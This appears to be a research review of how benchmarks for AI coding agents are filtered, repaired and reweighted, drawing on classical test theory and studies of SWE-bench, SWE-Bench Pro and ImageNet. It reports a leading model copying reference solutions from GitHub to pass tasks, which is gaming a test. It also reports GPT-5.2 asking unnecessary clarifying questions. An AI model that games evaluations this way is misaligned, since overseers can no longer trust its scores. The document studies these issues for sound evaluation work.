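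Agents could often do so too. In early 2026, five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Giving a simple agent written notes about the project's conventions raised its score by 6.4 points. The same notes didn't help an agent with better search and diagnostic tools, which suggests that it could already find much of what it needed. Harvest therefore shows that fixed tests can grade some informal requests fairly, as long as the missing context is in the code.

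## When a more reliable test predicts real work better or worse

A clarity filter can make a benchmark's scores less noisy while making its tasks less like ordinary work. Less noise helps the scores predict how well agents will do at real work, but less realistic tasks make the prediction worse. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, has a formula for weighing the two effects against each other.

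### The formula and an example

The theory divides every observed score into a true score and an error. The true score is the average someone would get over endless repetitions of the same test, so it leaves out luck. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. At a reliability of 0.6, 60% of the variation in agents' scores comes from stable differences between the agents and 40% comes from error.

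Noise weakens the correlation between test scores and anything they might predict. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the general formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. If real work is treated as measured without error, the formula becomes

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

The observed correlation is the correlation between agents' benchmark scores and their performance at real work. The true correlation is what it would be if the scores contained no noise. In this invented example, a filter makes a benchmark much more reliable but narrows its range of tasks.

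| Set | Reliability | True correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Filtered | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.66 |

The filtered set predicts real work slightly less well, despite its higher reliability. Filtering would have paid off only if the true correlation had stayed above

0.9 × √(0.6 / 0.9) = 0.73.

Builders gain less from improving reliability if their benchmark is already fairly reliable. Raising reliability from 0.6 to a perfect 1.0 would increase the observed correlation by at most 29%, while raising it from 0.8 would increase the correlation by at most 12%. A modest loss of realism would cancel that smaller gain.

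Discarding tasks also lowers reliability, because chance affects scores more on a shorter test. Randomly discarding half the tasks would lower a set's reliability from 0.9 to 0.82 by the standard Spearman–Brown formula, which assumes the tasks are much alike. The filter has to remove enough noise to make up for this loss.

### Why the formula is only a guide

Classical test theory assumes that errors average out to zero over many repetitions, but a faulty grader often makes the same error every time. On the pylint task with the unmentioned function name, an agent that always picks a different name fails on every run, however good its code is.

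*Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* defines the true score as the expected score over repetitions under identical circumstances. By that definition, the agent's true score on the pylint task is zero. The fault doesn't count as error, so it lowers the true correlation with real work rather than the reliability. Removing the task could therefore raise the true correlation, but the example assumed that filtering lowers it.

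A broken task that every agent fails affects neither number in the formula, because correlation depends only on the differences between agents.

Whether a fault looks random also depends on how researchers measure reliability. Rerunning the same agents on the same tasks reproduces most of the unfair results, so the benchmark looks reliable. Splitting the tasks into random halves and comparing the agents' scores on each would reveal more of the problem, because guessing the right name in one half doesn't help in the other. Reliability figures from before and after filtering are comparable only if both come from the same method.

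Higher reliability can make a test worse even if every grader is fair. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, recounts a 1946 argument by Ledyard Tucker. If all the items on a test are equally difficult and perfectly reliable, anyone who passes one passes them all, so the only possible scores are zero and 100%. A benchmark of only equally hard one-hour bug fixes would likewise fail to distinguish an agent that can just manage those fixes from one that can do a week's work.

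This is an extreme case. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) replied that the paradox covers a smaller range of cases when researchers use a correlation measure that allows for curved relationships. He also thought that people exaggerated its effect on real tests. The paradox is still a reason for builders not to judge a filter by reliability alone, particularly if the filter removes tasks from one end of the difficulty range.

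### Two ways a score can lose its meaning

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two main threats to the meaning of a test score. The test may leave out important parts of what it is supposed to measure (construct underrepresentation), or scores may differ for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to measure (construct-irrelevant variance). Messick describes the second as "excess reliable variance", so a high reliability figure doesn't rule it out.

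Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard or too easy. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading skill, so that poor readers seem to know less than they do. The scikit-learn task with the unstated warning text similarly underrates agents that can fix bugs but can't guess the wording. Irrelevant easiness occurs when, for example, some people already know the passage in a reading test. GPT-5.2 had a similar advantage on the Django task whose parameter it remembered.

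A clarity filter reduces irrelevant variance by removing unclear tasks, but it may also remove part of the work the benchmark should measure. For example, removing the scikit-learn task also removes a decision that people settled by discussion. If the filter also discards sound long tasks by mistake, the benchmark covers less of that work without reducing irrelevant variance.

What counts as irrelevant depends on what the score is for. Messick points out that reading skill is irrelevant to a test of subject knowledge, but relevant if the aim is to predict success in a job that requires both. Similarly, working out what a vague request means is irrelevant to whether an agent can repair a known bug, but relevant to whether it could replace a developer who deals with customers. Guessing the exact text of an unstated warning is irrelevant for either purpose.

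### How filtering for agreement changed ImageNet scores

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much a filter based on human agreement can change image-recognition scores. They built new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They showed paid annotators grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image that belonged to a given category, such as "throne". At least ten annotators saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

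Recht and colleagues assembled three sets of 10,000 images from one pool of candidates, using different rules for each set. They checked each set by hand and removed images with wrong labels. The last column shows how existing models' average accuracy on each set differed from their average accuracy on the original ImageNet test images.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
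|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing the selection rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, even though all three sets came from the same source and had checked labels. Nearly all the neural networks that Recht and colleagues tested had accuracies within a range roughly that wide. The images that people agreed on most were also easier for the models, so requiring more agreement made the test easier.

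This shows how large the effect can be, but it doesn't show that clarity filters have the same effect on agent tasks. Annotators who select an image are in effect classifying it, as the model does, so it is unsurprising that the same images are easy for both. Reviewers of agent tasks judge whether the grading is fair, usually without attempting the task. Even images whose labels annotators agree on can be hard for a model. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that people may readily confirm the label of a photograph containing several objects, while a model may have trouble learning which object the label refers to.

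The images in the first row of the table had slightly higher selection frequencies than the originals, which averaged 0.71, yet accuracy fell by almost 12 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies.

They explain the effect with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. The kept coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will average five heads in the next ten flips.

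Something similar happens with images. The candidates from the photo site Flickr were on average less recognisable than the originals, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be partly due to chance for a candidate than for an original. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators, the average frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the set meant to match them. After they corrected for this noise, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6.

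Their simplified model shows how the number of annotators matters. If each image gets n independent yes-or-no judgments, the "matched" set is a mixture in which a share

n / (n + c)

has the intended selection frequencies and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The constant c depends on how varied the images are. With the value of 4 that they use for illustration, ten annotators give a set that is 71% as intended, and three annotators give one that is only 43% as intended.

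The model describes matching images, not discarding tasks, so these percentages don't apply to SWE-bench, though the underlying problem does. OpenAI's three reviewers often disagreed, so some tasks must have passed because their reviewers happened to be lenient. The approvals used to select tasks therefore can't also show how clean the benchmark is. A later rereading of tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted found fault with about a fifth of them. Some of those objections are debatable, but lucky approvals would produce this kind of result.

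Noise of this kind can also distort comparisons of tasks with the same time estimate. If a filter removes long tasks more often than short ones, most of the kept tasks will be short. A kept task estimated at over an hour is then more likely than a discarded task with the same estimate to be a shorter one that reviewers overestimated, so it will tend to be easier. The effect was probably small in OpenAI's comparison, because the earlier subset, Lite, also had few long tasks, yet solve rates within its time bands were about the same as in the full benchmark.

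### The case for testing only on settled items

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, argue for removing items that annotators disagree about. They model language tasks in which annotators sort items into two categories, always agreeing on easy items and flipping a coin on hard ones. Under this model, two people who label 1,000 items and agree on 900 will have agreed on some hard items by chance, up to 125 at 95% confidence.

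The "correct" answer on those 125 items is arbitrary, so a system gets them right or wrong by chance. Chance alone could make two equally good systems differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the set. That limit is deliberately cautious. The usual approximation gives about 16 answers, or 1.8%, which is still larger than many of the improvements researchers report. Including the 100 disputed items would add more noise, so Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing only on agreed items and publishing an estimate of the remaining noise.

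They don't want researchers to forget the hard items, which show where the theory behind the categories is incomplete. An item can join the test set once the theory can settle it. However, "hard" in their model means nobody can say what the right answer is. An agent task can be hard to complete and still have a result that everyone would recognise as correct. The argument therefore supports removing tasks with a disputed standard of success, but not tasks that merely take a long time or require expert knowledge.

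A later experiment shows that a test set made up only of clear items can hide a system's advantage on harder ones. For *Difficult Cases* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2014), 20 people judged whether words in a text were related to anything earlier in it. A system trained only on items with strong agreement was right on 78.1% of similar test items, but on only 64.3% of items with weaker majorities. A second system, trained on both kinds of item, did worse on the first group (76.4%) but better on the second (65.4%). Both differences were small but statistically significant.

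### Ranking agents

Messick treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. The same filtered set of tasks can therefore be good enough for one purpose and misleading for another.

A filter that raises every agent's score by ten points doesn't change their ranking. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by almost 12 points on the new set of images, but the order of the systems barely changed. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would explain this, in which each system has a single level of skill, each image has a level of difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them. Making the images harder or easier would then move every score in the same direction and leave the order unchanged.

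The model fails when systems have different strengths, like the two in *Difficult Cases* or an agent that is unusually good at long tasks. The AI models also ranked differently in the experiments with incomplete instructions. A filtered set can rank agents well on the kind of work it contains and still give the wrong order for work it leaves out.

If the only aim is to rank agents, a representative set of tasks may be inefficient, because tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails don't separate them. *EarlyEval* (2026), a method for stopping agent runs early, cites research in which keeping only tasks of medium difficulty cut costs and largely preserved leaderboard order. But agents' percentage scores on such a set are a poor guide to their performance on ordinary work.

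Removing grading errors doesn't necessarily make a ranking of agents trustworthy. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, regraded the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified with the strengthened tests from *SWE-ABS*. The new tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, while neighbouring agents in the ranking were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

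The correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in which one agent had been ahead. When Dong and colleagues instead removed the same share of passes at random, about 8 pairs also reversed, with a plausible range of 4 to 11. The original order of close neighbours was mostly noise, so almost any change of that size would have changed it. The rank changes in Auto Benchmark Audit after flagged tasks were excluded may have the same explanation, since many of those entries were also nearly tied.

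Better tests still helped to separate stronger agents from weaker ones. Before the correction, the leading group, made up of the leader and all agents statistically indistinguishable from it, included 23 of the 30 agents. Afterwards, it included only five. But no two agents next to each other in the ranking became clearly distinct.

Having too few tasks is a major obstacle. On Verified's 500 tasks, the statistical test could detect a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, but the largest gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.4 points. The detectable gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so a filter that discards tasks makes small gaps harder to detect. Detecting a 1.4-point gap 80% of the time would take about 20 times as many tasks, or roughly 10,000.

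These results mainly concern weak tests, but clarity filters mainly target unfair failures. Dong and colleagues had no per-agent data on unfair failures, so they simulated them. When they assumed the same rate for every agent, no neighbouring pair of agents became distinct.

Dong and colleagues also describe a way to get more information from each task without discarding any, which is to report a measured quantity instead of a pass or fail. Scores on the 40 programming contests in ALE-Bench separate the top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it beat the median human, all ten fell into one group. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of the 89 tasks have tests that measure a quantity, such as how fast a database query runs, and then reduce it to a pass or fail. Reporting the quantity could help separate agents on those tasks. It would do little for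 ordinary bug fixes, since none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified measures such a quantity.

### Estimating performance at work

Someone deciding how much work to give an agent needs to know how often it will succeed, and a correlation between benchmark scores and success at work can't show this. If every agent scored 30 points higher on a benchmark than at work, the correlation would be perfect, but each agent's score would overstate its success rate at work by 30 points.

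The difficulty mix and the kinds of work matter more for predicting how well an agent will do real work than for ranking agents. Adding tasks reduces random noise but not selection bias. A score near 50% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and 2,000 tasks would halve it. The composition effect in the invented benchmark of short and long tasks would stay at 7.3 points however many tasks the builders collected and filtered the same way.

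In the same example, the filtered score was still closer to what the agent would have achieved if someone had repaired every task, because unfair failures made the unfiltered score 11.2 points too low. The unfiltered score could be closer if fewer tasks were broken or the filter wrongly removed more sound tasks. Both scores could also be too high for a workplace where requests are usually vague, because even the repaired tasks state everything the grader requires.

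### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model can't yet do something dangerous. For that purpose, the worst error is to underestimate the model, which is why OpenAI cleaned SWE-bench.

Suppose an agent fails all 20 tasks in a safety test. If the tasks are sound and representative, its true success rate on such work could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If 10 of the tasks are broken, only the other 10 provide evidence, and the limit rises to 26%. An assessor who didn't know about the broken tasks would be too confident that the agent was safe.

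When filtering removes the hard tasks, an agent that fails even the easy ones that remain probably can't do harder work of the same kind. But if it passes nearly all of them, the test can't show whether it could also do the hard and dangerous work. The developer may then have to treat the model as dangerous when a harder test would have shown that it wasn't.

Leaving out a kind of work can be more serious than leaving out a level of difficulty. *SWE-rebench V2* leaves out software that depends on several services. If the danger lies in a model running such software, its failures on self-contained bug fixes are weak evidence that it can't do so, however fair the grading is.

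## Keeping hard tasks: repair, clarification and reweighting

When builders delete a hard task because its instruction or grader is faulty, they also lose a test of difficult work. They can often keep the task by repairing it or by letting the agent ask for missing information. If neither works, they can give more weight to similar tasks that remain. Each remedy takes time or money and can introduce new errors.

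### Adding what the instruction left out

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) repaired instructions from the start when they built *SWE-Bench Pro*. The instructions have up to three parts. The problem statement reads like a GitHub issue and draws on the original issue, commits and pull request. A list of requirements covers behaviour that the tests check, including the exact text of an error message if a test looks for it. Where needed, an interface section names the functions and classes that the tests call. With these additions, the scikit-learn task with the unstated warning and the pylint task with the unmentioned function name would have been fair.

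They also let the builders keep large tasks. Deng and colleagues excluded trivial changes of up to ten lines, and their reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. By contrast, 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines.

The additions raise scores substantially. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of tasks with the full instructions and 8.4% with only the problem statement, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to tests that reject correct solutions when agents have to guess names and details. That is probably part of the reason, but a list of requirements also covers cases an agent would otherwise overlook, which makes the work easier. Separating the two effects would require reading the patches that failed with the short instructions and counting how many were correct.

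Critics say the requirements give away more of the solution than an agent needs to pass the tests. In the informal audit of 100 Pro tasks, the requirements often described the developers' own implementation, including details that no test checks. Dan and colleagues later found some clear cases. One instruction for the encrypted email program Tutanota named the function to edit and the call that needed new error handling. They replaced those details with a description of the error the program should raise.

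But they listed such leaks as the main fault in only 22 of the 731 public tasks, and their engineers often disagreed with the auditors about them. Of the 45 tasks whose flags the engineers rejected, 26 had been flagged for leaking the solution. The opposite fault was more common, as the tests in 141 tasks still required something that the instruction did not include, even with its added requirements. Each task is counted only once, under its main fault, so the counts of 22 and 141 may be too low.

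### Repairing the grader

Some repairs leave the difficulty of a task unchanged. In a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, every correct patch had to edit one settings file. The hidden tests edited the same file, and the old grading software could not combine the two edits, so it failed correct work. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs to conflicts of this kind. The new software restores the file before adding the tests, and the same patch passes.

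Dan and colleagues made more than half of their repairs to the grading software or environment. They would not rewrite a test to match an instruction, so whether a task was kept depended on which part of it was faulty.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | 8% |
| Tests demand something unstated | 119 | 22 | 16% |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | 18% |
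| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | 97% |
| Other | 15 | 6 | 29% |

Repair can therefore act as a filter too. Dan and colleagues discarded nearly every task with insufficient tests, because their engineers did not write new ones. They also discarded tasks whose tests checked how the developers had written the fix, because describing that fix in the instruction would have revealed the solution. Still, they lost 12% of the original tasks, while OpenAI's review of SWE-bench lost 68%.

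The work took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audits flagged. OpenAI's review took about 80 minutes per task, but it covered every task in the sample, including the sound ones. Repair is therefore practical if an automated audit can first narrow down the tasks. The total time was probably higher than 404 hours, since engineers had already revised 387 tasks in an earlier round.

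A separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from 119 public tasks that people had reported as faulty. According to Aggarwal and Hu, its builders revised 102 of them, 75 because of overly narrow tests. The reports probably missed many faults, since Aggarwal and Hu's judges also flagged 201 of the 656 tasks outside those 75. The builders checked their revisions by running models on them, but a model may pass because it remembers the original fix. Dan and colleagues avoided this problem by having a second engineer do a blind check.

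The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed fixes to 22 of its 89 tasks, so deleting those tasks would have removed about a quarter of the benchmark. Four of the fixes were routine changes to computing resources or reference solutions. The other 18 tasks had 21 faults, and Wang and colleagues report that their auditing agent independently found 14 of these and partly identified three more. It also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not listed. Reviewers checked seven of these tasks by hand and fully confirmed eight of the agent's 11 findings, so even a careful list of repairs can be incomplete.

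### Scores before and after repair

The effect of repairs on scores is hard to isolate because builders often stop agents from cheating at the same time, and the resulting drop in scores can hide a gain from the repairs. On SWE-bench Pro, one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still passed only 237 of them when Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub. With leaks blocked in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, that is a net loss of 23 percentage points, while repairing 102 tasks could add at most 14.

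*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training experiment at Alibaba that tested the same coding model on three versions of Pro. The results allow a rough comparison of deletion and repair.

| Version | Tasks | Changes to the original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original public set | 731 | None | 56.4% |
| Pro-618 | 618 | 113 deleted | 58.0% |
| Pro V2, by Dan and colleagues | 642 | 391 repaired, 89 deleted | 86.2% |

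Even if the model had failed all of the 89 tasks, deleting them could have raised the original score to at most 64.2%. The other 22 points must come from fairer grading, fuller instructions or differences in how Zhao and colleagues ran the model. They used different agent software for Pro-618 and V2, and warn that scores from different versions and settings are not interchangeable. The comparison still suggests that deleting the 113 tasks left many of Pro's faults in place, unless V2's fuller instructions made the work much easier.

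The 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested on V2 scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. These systems could evidently solve many tasks that had looked hard, although some systems may have seen the public fixes in training. So that the overall scores don't hide results on difficult tasks, Dan and colleagues report separate scores for 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. These scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the 51 and Gemini only 30.

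Dan and colleagues edited 39 of the instructions after choosing the 51 tasks, so some of the tasks may have qualified as hard because their instructions were unclear. Builders who repair a hard subset should remeasure its difficulty after the repairs.

### Letting the agent ask

Builders can also leave a request vague and give the agent a simulated user to question. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) converted 75 clear tasks from three coding benchmarks into conversations. A language model that knows the full instructions plays the user. It starts with a brief request, inspects the agent's work, and reveals the other requirements one at a time. The original grader then checks the result. The researchers modelled the simulated user on the most common type of user in recorded coding sessions, an experienced developer who writes short messages and keeps asking for corrections.

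| Agent | Full instructions | Simulated user | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The two strongest agents lost about half their score, while Sonnet 4.6 lost little. Opus's lead over Sonnet shrank from 29 points to 8, so the scores with full instructions had overstated how much better Opus would be at this kind of work. The size of the gap is uncertain because, with so few tasks, Opus's true rate could be between 20% and 34%.

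The simulated user can also make mistakes. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label the causes of 287 failed attempts. About a third of the labels were for technical errors and another third were for requirements that the agent had forgotten. About 12% were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which are faults in the benchmark.

Scores also depend on which model plays the user. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the user, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7%. With GPT-5.5 as the user, Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0%. The gaps are only two and five tasks, so the reversal may be chance. Still, builders who tested only one model as the user would not have seen the ranking change.

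Builders must also decide how willing the user is to answer. Pu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 tool-use tasks with missing details and varied what they told it about the user. When told the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average progress score was 25.6 points higher than when it had nobody to ask. When told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points.

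A pass rate doesn't penalise needless questions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its attempts on these tasks. Across all the study's benchmarks, a model reviewer judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything. Builders who care about interruptions should report the number of questions alongside the score.

Both experiments began with clear tasks, so the simulated user had a complete set of answers. A discarded vague task can be used this way only after someone finds those answers. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) keeps the original request and recovers the missing requirements from records of the developers' work. For the scikit-learn task, such records would include the discussion in which the maintainers decided to retire the ignored setting. But these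 records contain only the decision that people made, so a grader based on them may still reject another decision that the maintainers would have accepted.

### Graders that accept more than one solution

If builders can foresee the reasonable interpretations of a vague task, they can write a grader that accepts all of them, as the OSWorld team did for the task of joining two files. This becomes difficult when there are many possible solutions, because the grader may reject correct ones that the builders overlooked.

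Checking what a program does instead of how its code is written avoids some of this work. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) contains 200 bugs from 200 web applications, with open-ended instructions. An AI agent grades each repair by using the application in a browser to check that the bug is gone and that other behaviour still works, so function names don't affect the grade.

The grading agent judged the bug fixed in 99.8% of runs on the developers' repairs and in 0.2% of runs on the unrepaired applications, at an average cost of $0.16. These are the easiest cases to grade, and the figures don't show how often the agent would accept a partial repair or reject an unusual but correct one. The method also works only for faults that are visible in a browser, and people had to reproduce every bug by hand.

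Human experts can judge a wider range of work, but their judgments vary, and METR's maintainers turned down some fixes that their own projects had accepted. Experts' time is also expensive. Most of the work of repairing a task is done once, while expert graders must read every new submission. Grading 30 agents on Verified's 500 tasks would mean reading 15,000 patches. At 27 minutes each, the average time OpenAI's reviewers spent on a task, that would take 6,750 hours.

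Having experts review only the 2,434 failed patches on tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged would take about 1,100 hours. This would miss patches that passed when they should have failed, so reviewing a random sample of all the patches would be a better use of the time.

### Reweighting the tasks that remain

If builders can't restore the missing tasks, they can change how much the remaining ones count. The simplest method is to score each difficulty band separately and then average the results by each band's share of the target population:

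weighted score = Σ W × s,

where W is the band's share of the target population and s is the agent's score on the band's remaining tasks.

SWE-bench Verified shows how much this can matter. The average scores below are calculated from Aggarwal and Hu's results for 30 leading entries. The target is the mix of tasks in the sample that OpenAI's reviewers examined.

| Estimated time | Share of Verified | Share of reviewed sample | Average score |
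|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 38.8% | 24.5% | 86% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52.2% | 53.3% | 72% |
| Over 1 hour | 9.0% | 22.2% | 38% |

With Verified's own mix, the average score is 74%. With the mix of the reviewed sample, it is

0.245 × 86% + 0.533 × 72% + 0.222 × 38% = 68%.

Some of this drop comes from broken tasks, since the judges flagged long tasks most often and the new weights make each long task count about 2.5 times as much as before. On unflagged tasks alone, the weighted score is 83%, compared with 87% for Verified's mix. Builders should therefore repair tasks before reweighting them, or the weights will magnify the remaining faults.

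The reviewed sample may also be the wrong target for reweighting, because it represents what the SWE-bench pipeline collected, which already favoured small, isolated fixes. A score for Python maintenance in general requires an estimate of how that work divides between short and long jobs, and errors in that estimate carry over into the score.

Weights have little effect on an agent's overall score when the agent does about equally well on every kind of task. Zhao and colleagues divided Pro-618 into three categories of software, on which their model scored 58.1%, 59.4% and 56.6%. Any weighting of these categories would give an overall score between 56.6% and 59.4%.

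Builders can also weight each remaining task by the inverse of its chance of being kept. In OpenAI's review, about 12% of long tasks and 37% of shorter ones survived, so each surviving long task would get a weight of about 8.4 and each shorter one about 2.7. With only these two groups, the result is the same as averaging by band. But weighting also lets builders estimate the chance from several features at once, such as the expected time, the size of the fix and the repository.

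Neither method corrects for a filter that removes the harder tasks among those with the same recorded features.

The weights also make scores less precise. Verified has only 45 tasks estimated to take over an hour, so if an agent solves half of them, its score on those tasks has a margin of error of about ±15 points at 95% confidence. For an agent with the average scores in the table, reweighting would widen the margin on the overall score from about ±3.6 to ±4.4 points, and half of the variance would come from the 45 long tasks.

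Reweighting is least reliable for very rare tasks. Only three of the roughly 48 tasks estimated at over four hours are in Verified, so each would have to represent about 16. Solving one more of them would raise the weighted score by almost one point, compared with 0.2 points in the unweighted score. Builders can reduce this noise by merging rare tasks with a neighbouring time band, but they must then assume that a two-hour task can stand in for a two-day one.

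### When a kind of task is missing

No weight can restore a kind of task that has disappeared completely, because nothing remains to weight. Builders can still calculate how much the missing part could matter. If a fraction m of the target population is missing and the agent scores s on the rest, its true score lies between

(1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m.

The lower limit is the agent's score if it would fail all the missing tasks, and the upper limit is its score if it would solve them all. If a tenth of the tasks are missing and the agent solves half of the rest, its true score is between 45% and 55%. The range is as wide as the missing share, and collecting more of the other tasks does not narrow it. If the missing tasks are no easier for the agent than the rest, the upper limit falls to 50%.

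The same calculation can be applied to deleted tasks without assuming that they resemble the ones kept. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on Pro V2, but it could score as low as 87% on a fully repaired set of 731 tasks if it failed all 89 discarded ones. For Verified, the review removed so many tasks that the limits are almost useless. An agent that solves 74% of the tasks that passed could solve anywhere from 23% to 92% of the whole sample.

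Repairing a small random sample of the deleted tasks would narrow such a range considerably. Suppose builders repair 50 tasks from the missing tenth, and the agent solves 15 of them. Its estimated score on the missing part is 30%, with a margin of about 13 points. Because that part is only a tenth of the population, this margin adds 1.3 points to the uncertainty of the overall score. The overall estimate becomes 48%, replacing the 10-point range. At two hours per task, the repairs would take about 100 hours. The same 50 repairs would leave a margin of almost 9 points for Verified, where two-thirds of the sample is missing.

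Sampling works only if people can repair the tasks. A job that depends on a client's answers or a live service may need a newly written task. After its audit of Pro, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers build for testing models. These developers can match the instruction to the grader from the start and include work that public repositories lack. But their tasks reflect what they thought to include, so builders still need to know how common each kind of task is in real work to describe that work accurately.

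### What a benchmark should publish

Readers can check for selection bias only if they know which tasks the builders removed. Builders should therefore publish a list of the removed tasks, the reason for each removal, and difficulty estimates for both the kept and the removed tasks. OpenAI's release of its reviewers' annotations for Verified is a good example. The same people or model should estimate difficulty for both groups in the same way, because otherwise a difference between the groups may just reflect a change of method.

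Each reviewer's labels are also worth publishing, because the reasons for removing a task are partly a matter of opinion. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, human reviewers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the fault categories the agents assigned. With those labels, someone who thinks a filter was too strict could restore the tasks that only one reviewer rejected and recalculate the scores.

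Builders should also run the same agents, with the same settings, on the task set before and after filtering. If they repaired some tasks and deleted others, they should report how much each kind of change affected the scores, and measure the effect of any new protection against cheating separately. Publishing results for each task would let readers apply their own weights or ignore faults they consider minor.

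Zhao and colleagues followed much of this advice when they built Pro-618. They removed 113 tasks on the basis of published audits and kept the remaining list fixed throughout their experiments. They give their reasons, which include instructions that leave the required result undetermined, reference solutions that fail when rerun, and tests that don't match the instruction. They account for the exclusions in an appendix. They caution that they used Pro-618 to choose between versions of their model during training, which could make its scores slightly too high.

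Readers can estimate how the model did on the removed tasks from its scores on the full and filtered sets. A score of 56.4% on 731 tasks is about 412 passes, and 58.0% on 618 is about 359. If the two evaluations are comparable, the model passed about 53 of the 113 excluded tasks, or 47%. If all 113 had been impossible, removing them would have raised its score to 67%. Many of them must therefore have been solvable, or had graders that accepted wrong or remembered solutions.
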